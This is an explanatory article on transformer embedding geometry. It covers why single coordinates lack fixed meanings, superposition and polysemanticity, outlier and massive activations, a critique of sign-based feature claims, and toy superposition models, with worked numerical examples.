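# What the dimensions of transformer embeddings represent, and why one dimension can carry several relations

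## Coordinates, directions and features in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It turns each piece of text into a vector, an ordered list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and computes everything else by multiplying, adding and reshaping these vectors. Researchers want to know what the numbers mean, for example whether the 412th number in the vector for "queen" relates to royalty or to being female. Often it relates slightly to both and to many other things, for reasons that differ from case to case.

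### From a word to a prediction

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token embedding. Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and each embedding has 4,096 numbers. The lookup ignores context, so "bank" gets the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a place that holds money.

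The token embedding is the starting value of a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer adds to. The model keeps one such vector for each position in the text. An attention layer takes vectors from other positions, multiplies them by learned matrices and adds the result, so the vector at "Barack" can hold information about the words before it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. It then multiplies the list by a second matrix to return it to the original length and adds the result to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and all the layer outputs so far, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer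 Circuits*.

After the last layer the model compares the finished vector with one output vector per vocabulary entry, the token's unembedding. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as

Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where λ(x) is the final vector for the text x and γ(y) is the unembedding of a candidate next token y. A larger dot product makes a token more probable. Since the original embedding is still one of the terms in the sum, part of the prediction comes straight from it. This direct path often seems to supply word pairs that no rule of grammar covers, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

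People use the word "embedding" for several of these vectors, which causes confusion. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, uses it only for the looked-up vectors. Much of the research on BERT, an early transformer, uses it for the residual stream at any layer, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* calls the final vector a "context embedding". The term also covers word embeddings such as GloVe, which predate transformers, give each word one vector and have no layers on top. A finding about one kind of embedding need not hold for the others. For example, by the middle of a network, the vector at "Barack" may hold as much information about the neighbouring tokens as about "Barack".

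### Why a coordinate has no meaning of its own

A coordinate is one of the d numbers in a vector. A direction is any line through the space. The direction along each axis corresponds to a single coordinate, but almost all directions are weighted mixes of several coordinates, such as three parts of the first to four parts of the second.

A two-dimensional example shows why the difference matters. Let a = (5, 0) and b = (10, 5). Their dot product is 5 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 50. Rotating the plane by about 53 degrees moves every point (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), so a becomes (3, 4) and b becomes (2, 11). Their dot product is still 6 + 44 = 50. Only the first coordinate of a was nonzero before the rotation, and both are nonzero after it, but the relation between a and b hasn't changed. The same is true of any rotation matrix R, because RᵀR = I and therefore (Ra) · (Rb) = aᵀRᵀRb = a · b.

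The argument also applies to the residual stream because the layers have access to it only through matrices. Suppose a layer computes Wx from the stream vector x. If we replace x with Rx and W with WRᵀ, the layer still computes (WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx. If we do the same wherever a layer reads from the stream, and rotate everything that is added to it, the model makes the same predictions with completely different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, after simplifying one normalisation step so that it treated all coordinates alike. The test loss, about 3.02, hardly changed, whereas training from a different random seed changed it far more.

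Predictions in fact leave even more freedom than this. Double the first coordinate of a, halve the first coordinate of b, and the dot product survives once more:

| Version | a | b | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 0) | (10, 5) | 50 | 0.89 |
| Rotated | (3, 4) | (2, 11) | 50 | 0.89 |
| Stretched | (10, 0) | (5, 5) | 50 | 0.71 |

If a is a final vector and b an unembedding, the stretched model makes the same predictions as the original, but their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) has changed. This is a problem for interpreting angles as meaning, as most research on overlapping directions does. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the standard training objective does not determine the ordinary inner product, and describes it as surprising that angles still sometimes reflect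 meaning reasonably well. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measurements by which coordinate changes preserve them. Any invertible linear change keeps points on one line if they started on one. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve angles, and uniform scaling changes absolute lengths.

Some parts of a transformer treat coordinates individually, and the argument fails for those parts. Inside an MLP layer, a function such as ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Rotating the list first would change which numbers become zero. Researchers say such a list has a privileged basis, and they call its coordinates neurons. Elhage and colleagues identify only two other vectors with a privileged basis: the one that marks which vocabulary entry a token is, and the attention pattern,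 which has one number for each position in the text.

The residual stream is not perfectly symmetrical either. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most transformers, gives each coordinate its own learned weight, and Adam, a widely used training algorithm, sets a separate step size for each weight. A few coordinates in trained models do behave oddly. Otherwise, a feature's direction should be spread thinly over all the axes, with about 1/√d of its length on each, or 1/64 in Llama 2 7B.

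### One offset for many word pairs

The best-known evidence that directions carry meaning predates the transformer. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found regularities in the word vectors of recurrent language models. For example, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe this finding in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

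Invented numbers show how the arithmetic works. Put "man" at (1, 2) and "woman" at (4, 3). The offset between them is (3, 1). Add it to "king" at (2, 7) and the result is (5, 8). If the nearest word to that point is "queen", the offset has solved the puzzle "man is to woman as king is to what?". Add the same (3, 1) to "uncle" at (−1, 4) and the result is (2, 5), which is where "aunt" ought to be. So

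woman − man ≈ queen − king ≈ aunt − uncle.

The gender offset in this space combines the first and second coordinates in a ratio of three to one, so it runs along neither axis. Both coordinates also differ between "king" and "uncle", which are both male, so neither is a "gender coordinate", even though the space has a gender direction.

Real vectors are less regular. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe reached 75% accuracy on analogy puzzles of this form but less than 30% on BATS, a larger test that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016. Lee and colleagues conclude that whether researchers find such offsets depends on the embedding model, the test and the linguistic feature.

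Analogy arithmetic also works only partly in transformers. Guha computed king − man + woman in a transformer's embedding matrix and looked for the closest tokens, leaving out any that contained "king", "woman" or "women". "Queen" was among the top 40, as was "girl". That is far better than chance in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, but if the equation held, "queen" would have been first.

### Features as directions

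The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such offsets. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "is in French" or "is female", and the hypothesis holds that a model's vector is approximately a sum of features, each with its own direction:

h ≈ b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ.

Here h is the vector, Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, xᵢ is the strength of that feature in the present input, and b is a constant. The vector for "queen" might contain a large amount of "female", a large amount of "royal" and some "noun". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which popularised the idea, explains that only the step from the strengths to the vector is linear, because it is a weighted sum. Working out the strengths from the text, such as how French or how royal something is, can take any amount of complicated computation.

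The formula is a stronger claim than the word analogies, and Yao and colleagues distinguish between the possible claims. One is that there is a constant offset between word pairs. Another is linear readout, which means that for some list of weights w, the dot product w · h gives the strength of the feature. The decomposition into a sum is a third claim. An offset and a readout are both lists of d numbers on a computer, but they respond differently to a change of coordinates. In the table above, if a is an offset, then b is its readout, and stretching the first coordinate of a meant shrinking the first coordinate of b.

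Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, on which every feature has a linear direction, from a weak one, on which some do. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. The weak version can't be refuted, because it allows any given feature to be an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the model, layer, feature and data for each claim. An experiment with a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello shows why the feature needs to be specified. The transformer represented the board linearly in terms of "my stone" and "your stone" rather than black and white. Linear readouts were right 99% of the time when trained on the first distinction, but only 62–75% of the time when trained on the second.

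### More features than dimensions

Nothing in the formula keeps the number of features n below the number of coordinates d. As long as n is no larger than d, all the directions can be at right angles, and the dot product of h with one direction picks out that feature alone. With more features than dimensions some directions have to overlap. Give every direction length 1 and leave out the constant, and the reading for feature j becomes

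h · Wⱼ = xⱼ + (the sum over all other features i of xᵢ times the cosine between Wᵢ and Wⱼ).

The second term is interference. If two directions have a cosine of 0.1 and the first feature is present at strength 10, the second feature appears to have strength 1 even when it is absent.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced it in small artificial networks. Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because two features that seldom occur together seldom interfere, and a nonlinear function can remove the small false readings that remain.

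Spaces with many dimensions have room for a surprising number of nearly perpendicular directions. If we draw two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions and scale both to length 1, their coordinates are around 1/64 in size, with random signs. The dot product is then a sum of 4,096 terms of about 1/4,096 each, and nearly all of it cancels because roughly half the terms are positive and half are negative. The remainder is typically about √4,096 = 64 terms' worth, or 1/64, and a cosine of 1/64 means an angle within one degree of perpendicular.

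The chance that two such directions have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1, about six degrees or more from perpendicular, is roughly one in seven billion. A hundred thousand random directions make five billion pairs, of which fewer than one is expected to overlap that much. These directions outnumber the dimensions 24 to 1, even though they haven't been arranged to reduce overlap. Guha fitted simulated random vectors with the formula k = exp(dε²/3.03), where k is the number of directions, d is the number of dimensions and ε is the largest overlap allowed. In this formula, doubling d squares k if ε stays the same.

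Guha estimates that Llama 2 7B has room for about 40 million nearly perpendicular directions at a tolerance of 0.0645. This figure is uncertain because it extrapolates more than a thousandfold from computer-optimised sets of at most 32,000 vectors, and a simpler formula in the same preprint fits nearly as well but gives about two billion. Guha calls the absolute values unreliable and adds that room for a direction is no evidence that a model uses it. Regardless of the exact figure, the maximum number of distinguishable directions is far above d.

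Polysemanticity is often confused with superposition. A coordinate or neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several features that look unrelated. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. Superposition is only one possible explanation for this observed behavior. For example, if "cat" lies along (0.6, 0.8) and "car" along (−0.8, 0.6), both coordinates respond to both features. There is still no superposition, because the two features have perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space. Bereska and Gavves also mention noise during training, which can lead a network to spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. Superposition does imply polysemanticity, because with more features than coordinates, at least one coordinate must respond to two of them.

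The term "distributed representation" is older and looser. It contrasts with what Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, calls local representation, where individual neurons correspond directly to interpretable variables. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the term has been used for two quite different strategies, and explains them with coloured shapes.

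Suppose there are sixteen objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one per object. A compositional code needs eight, four for colours and four for shapes, and a red circle activates two of them. The most compact code needs only four, since four on-off neurons have sixteen possible states. Both of the smaller codes are "distributed", but in the eight-neuron code "red" is represented the same way in every red object, so whatever a network learns about red things carries over to new ones. In the four-neuron code, the patterns for a red circle and a red square may have nothing in common, and for most colours no weighted sum of the neurons will pick out the objects of that colour.

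Olah thinks the two strategies compete for the same space. Features that can occur in any combination use up all the available patterns, so superposition has to use combinations that rarely or never occur. His example also shows that a readout can detect a property that has no separate feature in the code. In the sixteen-neuron code, adding up the neurons for red objects detects "red" perfectly.

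### Three causes of overlap

A relation links a subject to an object, as "capital of" links Paris to France. A single coordinate of the residual stream takes part in many relations because the axes are arbitrary, and almost any choice of axes spreads every feature over all of them. Overlap between the directions that two relations use is harder to explain, and may have any of three causes.

Feature directions can overlap because the model packs in more features than it has dimensions, which leaves some unrelated features at less than a right angle to each other. This kind of overlap doesn't reflect any similarity in meaning, and another training run might well have made different features overlap. When someone steers the model by adding a vector to its internal state, the overlap produces side effects unrelated to the intended change.

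Relations can also share a property. "Mother of", "sister of" and "aunt of" all have female answers, and a model that represents "female" as a single direction can use it for all three. Guha suspects that the embeddings of "cat" and "dog" are somewhat similar for a related reason, because both have a component along a common "animal" direction, but calls the idea speculative. If relations do share a property, a change along its direction should affect every relation that depends on it.

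The remaining cause is correlation between properties. Expensive hotels tend to be comfortable, so text about one property is often about the other. The properties are still distinct, because some expensive hotels are uncomfortable. A model may give them separate directions with a positive cosine between them. Adding the "expensive" direction to a vector then also increases the vector's component along the "comfortable" direction, in proportion to that cosine.

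Any of the three causes could produce a cosine of 0.3. Telling them apart requires evidence beyond the two vectors, such as how often the two features occur together in the training text, or whether the overlap disappears after removing the part that both directions share with a third feature.

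## What single coordinates show in trained transformers

In many trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream hold values far larger than all the others, so the axes are less arbitrary in practice than in theory. These outliers distort the usual measure of similarity between vectors, and researchers have partly worked out where they come from. Separately, one researcher argued in June 2026 that ordinary coordinates have readable meanings.

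### One coordinate can dominate cosine similarity

Let u = (1, −1, 20) and v = (−1, 1, 20). On the first two coordinates, the vectors point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. With the third coordinate included, the dot product is −1 − 1 + 400 = 398 and each squared length is 402, so the cosine is 0.99. The third coordinate makes the vectors look almost identical, even though it doesn't distinguish them, because it is large and has the same value in both.

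In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this effect in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, four early transformers with 768 coordinates each. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they averaged each term separately over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. If all coordinates counted equally, each would contribute about 0.13% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed about 99%. In the older word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe, no coordinate contributed much more than a tenth.

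Coordinate 667 in XLNet's final layer averaged 180, while the other coordinates averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A vector with 180 in that coordinate and typical values in the others would get about 99% of its squared length from it.

A large constant coordinate would push every cosine towards 1, but the other coordinates would still determine which pairs were more similar. Timkey and van Schijndel checked this by deleting the coordinate that contributed most to the cosines and comparing the new cosines with the old ones. The new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones in BERT's eleventh layer and 2.8% in XLNet's final layer, so which tokens counted as similar depended mostly on one coordinate.

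The values of these coordinates depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input. When the researchers set each coordinate to zero in turn, removing the ones that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet. In BERT, the difference between the coordinates' influence on cosine similarity and their influence on predictions was smaller.

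To correct for this, they standardised each coordinate by subtracting its average over a corpus and dividing by its standard deviation. The cosines then agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer. The final layers had seemed to represent word meaning badly, but after the correction they did about as well as the middle ones. A high cosine between two raw vectors may therefore arise just because both have the same large value in one coordinate, and not because of packed features, shared properties or correlated meanings.

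### Massive activations

Larger models have more extreme outliers. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found individual values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, these extreme values appear in two of the 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the starting token and the first full stop or newline. Timkey and van Schijndel had noticed the same kinds of token.

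The values stay largely constant whatever the text, so they carry little information about it. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe them as indispensable bias terms, constants that the model adds regardless of the input, and found that they make attention concentrate on the tokens that hold them. Deleting outliers in GPT-2 and XLNet had only a small effect, possibly because Timkey and van Schijndel deleted coordinates only in the last four layers, where little attention remains to be computed.

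Massive activations can also cause numerical overflow. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that values in Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, exceeded the maximum of a common 16-bit number format, about 65,500, which produced infinities and unusable gradients.

In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the onset of massive activations to one coordinate of the input to a particular MLP layer. Its position is fixed for each model. When the coordinate's value is large enough, or small enough in some models, massive activations appear in that layer's output.

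The explanation lies in the MLP layers of many recent models, which compute two lists of numbers from the input and multiply them entry by entry. If one input coordinate becomes very large, both lists grow in proportion to it and their products grow with its square. Mao and colleagues show that the output then approaches a mix of a few columns of the layer's second matrix, and those columns already have the shape of massive activations. So a single coordinate can have an identifiable function, but this one switches on a nearly constant output rather than representing a property such as "female".

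### Why the outliers lie along axes

Even a very strong feature shouldn't produce an outlier in a single coordinate if its direction is random. Elhage and colleagues investigated why such outliers occur, using the 200-million-parameter model from their rotation experiment. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had at least one outlier across 128 passages of 1,024 tokens.

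They also used kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, because it needs no arbitrary threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The coordinates of a random direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3, and so do the coordinates of a sum of many such directions. One coordinate at 20 times the typical size of the other 1,279 would raise the kurtosis to about 74. The kurtosis of the model's residual stream was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors.

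Layer normalisation does not seem to cause the heavy tails. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model with the version that treats all coordinates alike, the tails were if anything heavier. They also tested whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was the cause, by training models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the ordinary one.

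Comparing the rotated models also suggests why the heavy tails arise. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates the layers used to compute. When each point where a layer reads or writes had a different rotation, the heavy tails almost vanished from those coordinates too. Transformers evidently don't need special coordinates, which training produces as a side effect, mainly when all the layers work in the same coordinates.

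That left Adam, the training algorithm. Plain gradient descent changes the weights by a multiple of the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how the error depends on each weight. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), the step points along (3, 4). Rotating the axes, taking the step and rotating back gives the same result. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's gradients, so its first step is the same size for both weights and points along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), and rotating back gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (1, 1).

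Elhage and colleagues said they hadn't proved that Adam was responsible. Caples and Neuhaus then compared Adam with plain gradient descent and concluded that Adam was the cause, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. Caples explains that gradient descent has no mechanism for removing features that lie along axes, but a model trained with it is very unlikely to start with any. He guesses that a model trained first with Adam and then with gradient descent would keep its special coordinates. Caples says that Adam's unequal steps somehow lead features to line up with the axes, but how this happens is still unclear.

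### Reading categories from signs

Outliers show that the axes of a trained model are special in at least one respect. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, June 2026) makes the much broader claim that the sign of each coordinate carries content and its size carries confidence. On this account, a feature is a set of coordinates with a consistent pattern of signs, and it can be found without training anything. Nalagatla tested four language models: Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3-32B.

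In the first test, which used 200 prompts, Nalagatla replaced every number in the final vector with +1 or −1, according to its sign, and compared the result with the unembeddings as usual. The correct token stayed among the top five for 72% to 93% of the prompts in three of the models, and for 59.5% in Qwen3-32B. "Correct" evidently means the model's own first choice, since the unaltered vectors scored 100% or nearly 100%. Shuffling the signs among the coordinates reduced the score to zero.

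To test readability, Nalagatla ran each vocabulary entry through the model on its own and recorded the sign of each coordinate. Fifty hand-picked tokens served as examples of each of 175 categories, such as animals or emotions. If a share p of a category's examples and a share q of the whole vocabulary are positive on a coordinate, the coordinate's score for that category is (1 + p − q)/2, with p and q swapped if the category tends to be negative there. This score is an AUC, the chance that a random member of the category ranks above a random non-member, with ties counted as half. Coordinates that score at least 0.75 form the category's pattern, and a new token's score is the fraction of those coordinates on which its sign matches the pattern.

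| Model | Coordinates | Correct token in top five, signs only | Mean mutual information, single tokens (bits) | Best single coordinate (AUC) | Whole pattern (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 84% | 0.0014 | 0.801 | 0.980 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 72% | 0.0011 | 0.772 | 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 93% | 0.0051 | 0.844 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 59.5% | 0.0014 | 0.792 | 0.978 |

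The patterns also worked to some extent on words in context. In Qwen 3.5-4B, "train" matched 93% of the vehicle pattern when it meant a vehicle and 45% in "train the network". Across 77 words with two senses, three of the models gave the higher score to the right context in 77% to 80% of cases, while Qwen3-32B stayed near chance.

A revised version, *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026), puts the usual start-of-text marker before each token. This raised the number of categories that a single coordinate could detect in Gemma from 137 to all 175. The original method had recorded every token at the first position, an unusual place where Sun and colleagues found massive activations.

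The patterns do detect categories, but individual coordinates are much weaker detectors. For example, a coordinate with an AUC of 0.80 might be positive for 85% of animal words and 25% of the whole vocabulary. Qwen 3.5-4B has about 248,000 tokens, so about 62,000 would be positive on that coordinate, and nearly all of those would not be animal words.

### Independent coordinates can still mix features

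Nalagatla also argues that each coordinate is an independent channel, because the signs of different coordinates have little mutual information. Mutual information measures how much one sign reveals about another. If each coordinate is positive half the time, it ranges from 0 bits when the signs are independent to 1 bit when one determines the other. Across 1,000 random pairs of coordinates per model, the average was below 0.006 bits. Under the same assumption, 0.006 bits means that the two signs agree in about 55% of cases instead of 50%. The strongest pair, in Mistral, reached 0.094 bits, or about 68% agreement.

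These numbers suggest that pairs of coordinates are approximately independent, but independent coordinates can still each have more than one meaning. Suppose two independent features a and b each follow a bell curve with the same spread. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates become (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. These are also exactly independent, and each mixes both features equally.

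The measure also misses rare features, but for a different reason. A feature might be present in only 1% of tokens but force 900 coordinates, a third of the vector, to be positive whenever it is present. If the signs are otherwise random, any two of those coordinates share less than 0.0001 bits of information, which is too little to show up in these averages.

Nalagatla and colleagues also trained small networks that represented 41 and 46 features in 20 dimensions, so the features had to overlap. The average mutual information between signs was 0.0063 and 0.0056 bits, about the same as the ceiling reported for the language models. They take this to mean that the overlap has little practical effect when a network has enough room. The result also means that low mutual information can't rule out superposition. The revised version of their paper calls the independence functional rather than statistical,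 meaning that combining coordinates in more complicated ways doesn't help detect categories.

Nalagatla's feature counts are hard to reconcile with one meaning per coordinate. A search without labels in Qwen 3.5-4B started from 1,500 random tokens and found 1,500 features. Each used about 897 of the 2,560 coordinates, so an average coordinate belongs to about 525 of those features. Pairs of features share about 35% of their coordinates, as two random sets of 897 would. The revised search found 682,323 features in one layer of the same model. If each used the median of 137 coordinates, an average coordinate would belong to roughly 36,000 features.

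The coordinates assigned to a category also change between layers. Nalagatla found that a category's coordinates in different layers overlapped no more than expected by chance, so even on this account the 847th coordinate has no fixed meaning across the model.

### A pattern of signs is a direction

Counting matches with a sign pattern is a dot product. Let π be a vector with +1 or −1 on the k coordinates of a pattern and 0 everywhere else, and let s be the vector of a token's signs. The fraction of matches is

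1/2 + (π · s)/(2k).

So π is a direction whose weights happen to be equal in size. Rounding the token's vector to signs loses some information, but the readout is still a weighted sum over as many as hundreds of coordinates.

This affects how to interpret two comparisons in *Bag of Dims*. A trained linear readout reached an AUC of 0.9997, against 0.9814 for counting signs, and its weights almost always had the same signs as the patterns. A direction with substantial weights on hundreds of coordinates lies far from every axis, although Nalagatla calls such weights "axis-aligned". A small neural network did no better than the linear readout, which Nalagatla takes as evidence that relations between coordinates add nothing. But the linear readout can already use any direction in the space, so this comparison tests whether a readout needs to be nonlinear and doesn't show whether the axes matter.

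The same problem arises when Nalagatla changes the model's state. Flipping the signs of a category's coordinates at a late layer reduced the model's scores for that category's words. In Gemma, the scores of country names fell by 24, compared with about 4 when the same number of random coordinates changed sign. Two of the twenty combinations of model and category didn't respond clearly. Flipping a single coordinate did nothing, and the effect appeared only after 200 to 500 flips. Flipping a coordinate from x to −x is the same as adding −2x to it, so this amounts to adding a large vector, as steering does. Flipping one category's pattern also suppressed other categories, and the effect disappeared when Nalagatla left out the coordinates that the categories shared.

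A coordinate's sign also has meaning only relative to a chosen zero point. For some of their tests, Nalagatla and colleagues first subtract each coordinate's average value, taken either over single tokens or over running text. In Gemma, the two averages give different signs 48.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Classifiers limited to a few features are more accurate with the running-text average.

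### What rotated coordinates would show

Neither version compares the model's own coordinates with randomly rotated ones. Their controls include shuffled signs, random example tokens and models with random weights. In the untrained models, the best single coordinate averaged only 0.60 to 0.68, which shows that training creates the category information. But a rotation preserves all the information in a vector, so these controls can't show that single coordinates hold more of the category information on the original axes than on rotated ones.

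Simple arithmetic suggests that rotated coordinates might do well on the signs-only prediction test. The cosine between a vector and its signs equals the average absolute value of its coordinates divided by their root mean square. For coordinates that follow a bell curve, this is √(2/π), or about 0.80, in any number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found, by measuring kurtosis, that a random rotation makes the coordinates closely follow a bell curve. Replacing the rotated coordinates with their signs would therefore also keep most of the vector's direction. In the original coordinates, outliers can lower the cosine.

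Another of Nalagatla's results only partly fits this explanation. In all four models, top-five accuracy was higher with the signs of only the 800 largest coordinates than with the signs of all of them. If the coordinates follow a bell curve, keeping 800 of 2,560 raises the cosine between the signs and the original vector from 0.80 to 0.86, so an improvement is unsurprising whatever the axes. Keeping 800 of 4,096 or 5,120 would lower it to 0.78 or 0.74. The improvement in the two larger models therefore suggests that their original coordinates are unequal in size, as expected from the research on outliers.

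A proper control would multiply all the recorded vectors by one random rotation matrix and repeat the search with the same example tokens. Suppose animal words differ from other words by a shift in some direction. The rotation spreads that shift randomly over all the coordinates, so some receive several times more of it than others. Selecting the coordinates that best separate animal words from other words might again give a pattern that detects animals, even though the rotated axes are arbitrary.

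If the rotated patterns did as well as the originals, *Bag of Dims* would have found a way to read directions with little computation, which could still be useful. If they did much worse, the original axes would be special for content as well as for size, and Nalagatla's case would be considerably stronger. Even then, an axis that helps detect hundreds of categories wouldn't have one meaning. The test would require little more than a matrix multiplication on vectors the method already computes.

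## Fitting more features than dimensions into a small network

Claims about the coordinates of a language model are hard to check because nobody has a complete list of the model's features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves. They trained very small networks to represent known features in fewer dimensions than there were features, then looked at which direction each network used for each feature.

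### A network that compresses a list of features

The input is a list x of n numbers, one for the strength of each feature. A feature is absent (strength 0) with probability S, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network multiplies x by a matrix W to get a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to recover the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W is the direction Wᵢ that represents feature i, so h is a weighted sum of feature directions, as in the linear representation hypothesis. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction. The network then adds a constant to each result, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. Training minimises the average of

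L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i costs.

A network without the ReLU gains nothing by representing more than m features. Elhage and colleagues write its loss, roughly, as

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

Giving a feature a direction of length 1 removes its term from the left-hand sum, but any overlap with another direction, positive or negative, adds to the right-hand sum. With a ReLU, negative overlap causes no error when only one feature is present, because it pushes the readings of absent features below zero and the ReLU sets them back to zero, the correct value. A negative constant b can cancel the effect of small positive overlaps in the same way.

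### Two features in one dimension

Suppose a network has only one dimension for two equally important features, each of which is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). It can give the features weights +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Features | h | Readings | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1 − p)² |
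| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (0, 1) | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 2 | p² |

Only the last case fails, because the two features cancel. Both readings are 0, so each is wrong by 1, and the expected loss is 2p².

Alternatively, the network can use the whole dimension for feature 1 and always output the average, p, for feature 2. The error for feature 2 is then 1 − p when it is on and p when it is off, so the expected loss is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

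Sharing is better than guessing if 2p² < p(1 − p), which simplifies to p < 1/3. At p = 0.05, the loss is 0.005 for sharing and 0.0475 for guessing, almost ten times as much. At p = 0.5, the losses are 0.5 and 0.25, so guessing is better. Without the ReLU, feature 1 on its own would give the readings 1 and −1. The loss from sharing with these weights would then be 2p, which is worse than guessing at every value of p.

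For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the experiments, the same calculation gives p²/3 for sharing and p/3 − p²/4 for guessing. The threshold rises to 4/7 because a weak feature interferes little with the other. The threshold also depends on importance. If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, sharing is better in the on/off version only when p is below 1/12. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a range of sparsities and importances, and found that the best arrangement changes abruptly at such thresholds.

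### From right angles to a pentagon

How a network represents five features of different importance in two dimensions depends on how rare the features are. When every feature is always present, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and does not represent the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, it represents the four most important as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

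In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.31, while all other pairs are 144 degrees apart and have a cosine of −0.81. When one feature is on, the ReLU removes the negative overlaps, but cancelling the positive ones takes a negative b. If features are either on or off, directions with a squared length of 1.447 and b = −0.447 recover a single active feature exactly. Its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, its neighbours' outputs are 0.31 × 1.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the ReLU sets the other two, which are negative, to 0.

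The readings are wrong when two features that aren't neighbours are on together. Each then reads 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447, which is below zero, so both seem to be absent. The feature between them is off, but it receives 0.447 from each and still reads 0.447 after the constant b is added. This error is more misleading than the one in the one-dimensional case, where no absent feature seemed to be present. A half-strength feature also reads 0.28 instead of 0.5, so the size of b in the trained networks has to be a compromise.

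With one choice of axes, the five directions before lengthening are (1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95). The first coordinate is nonzero for all five features and the second for four. Rotating the pentagon changes these numbers but not the readings. Because we know all the features here, we can rule out that each coordinate has a single meaning researchers haven't found yet.

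To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues divide its squared length by the total overlap along its direction:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)².

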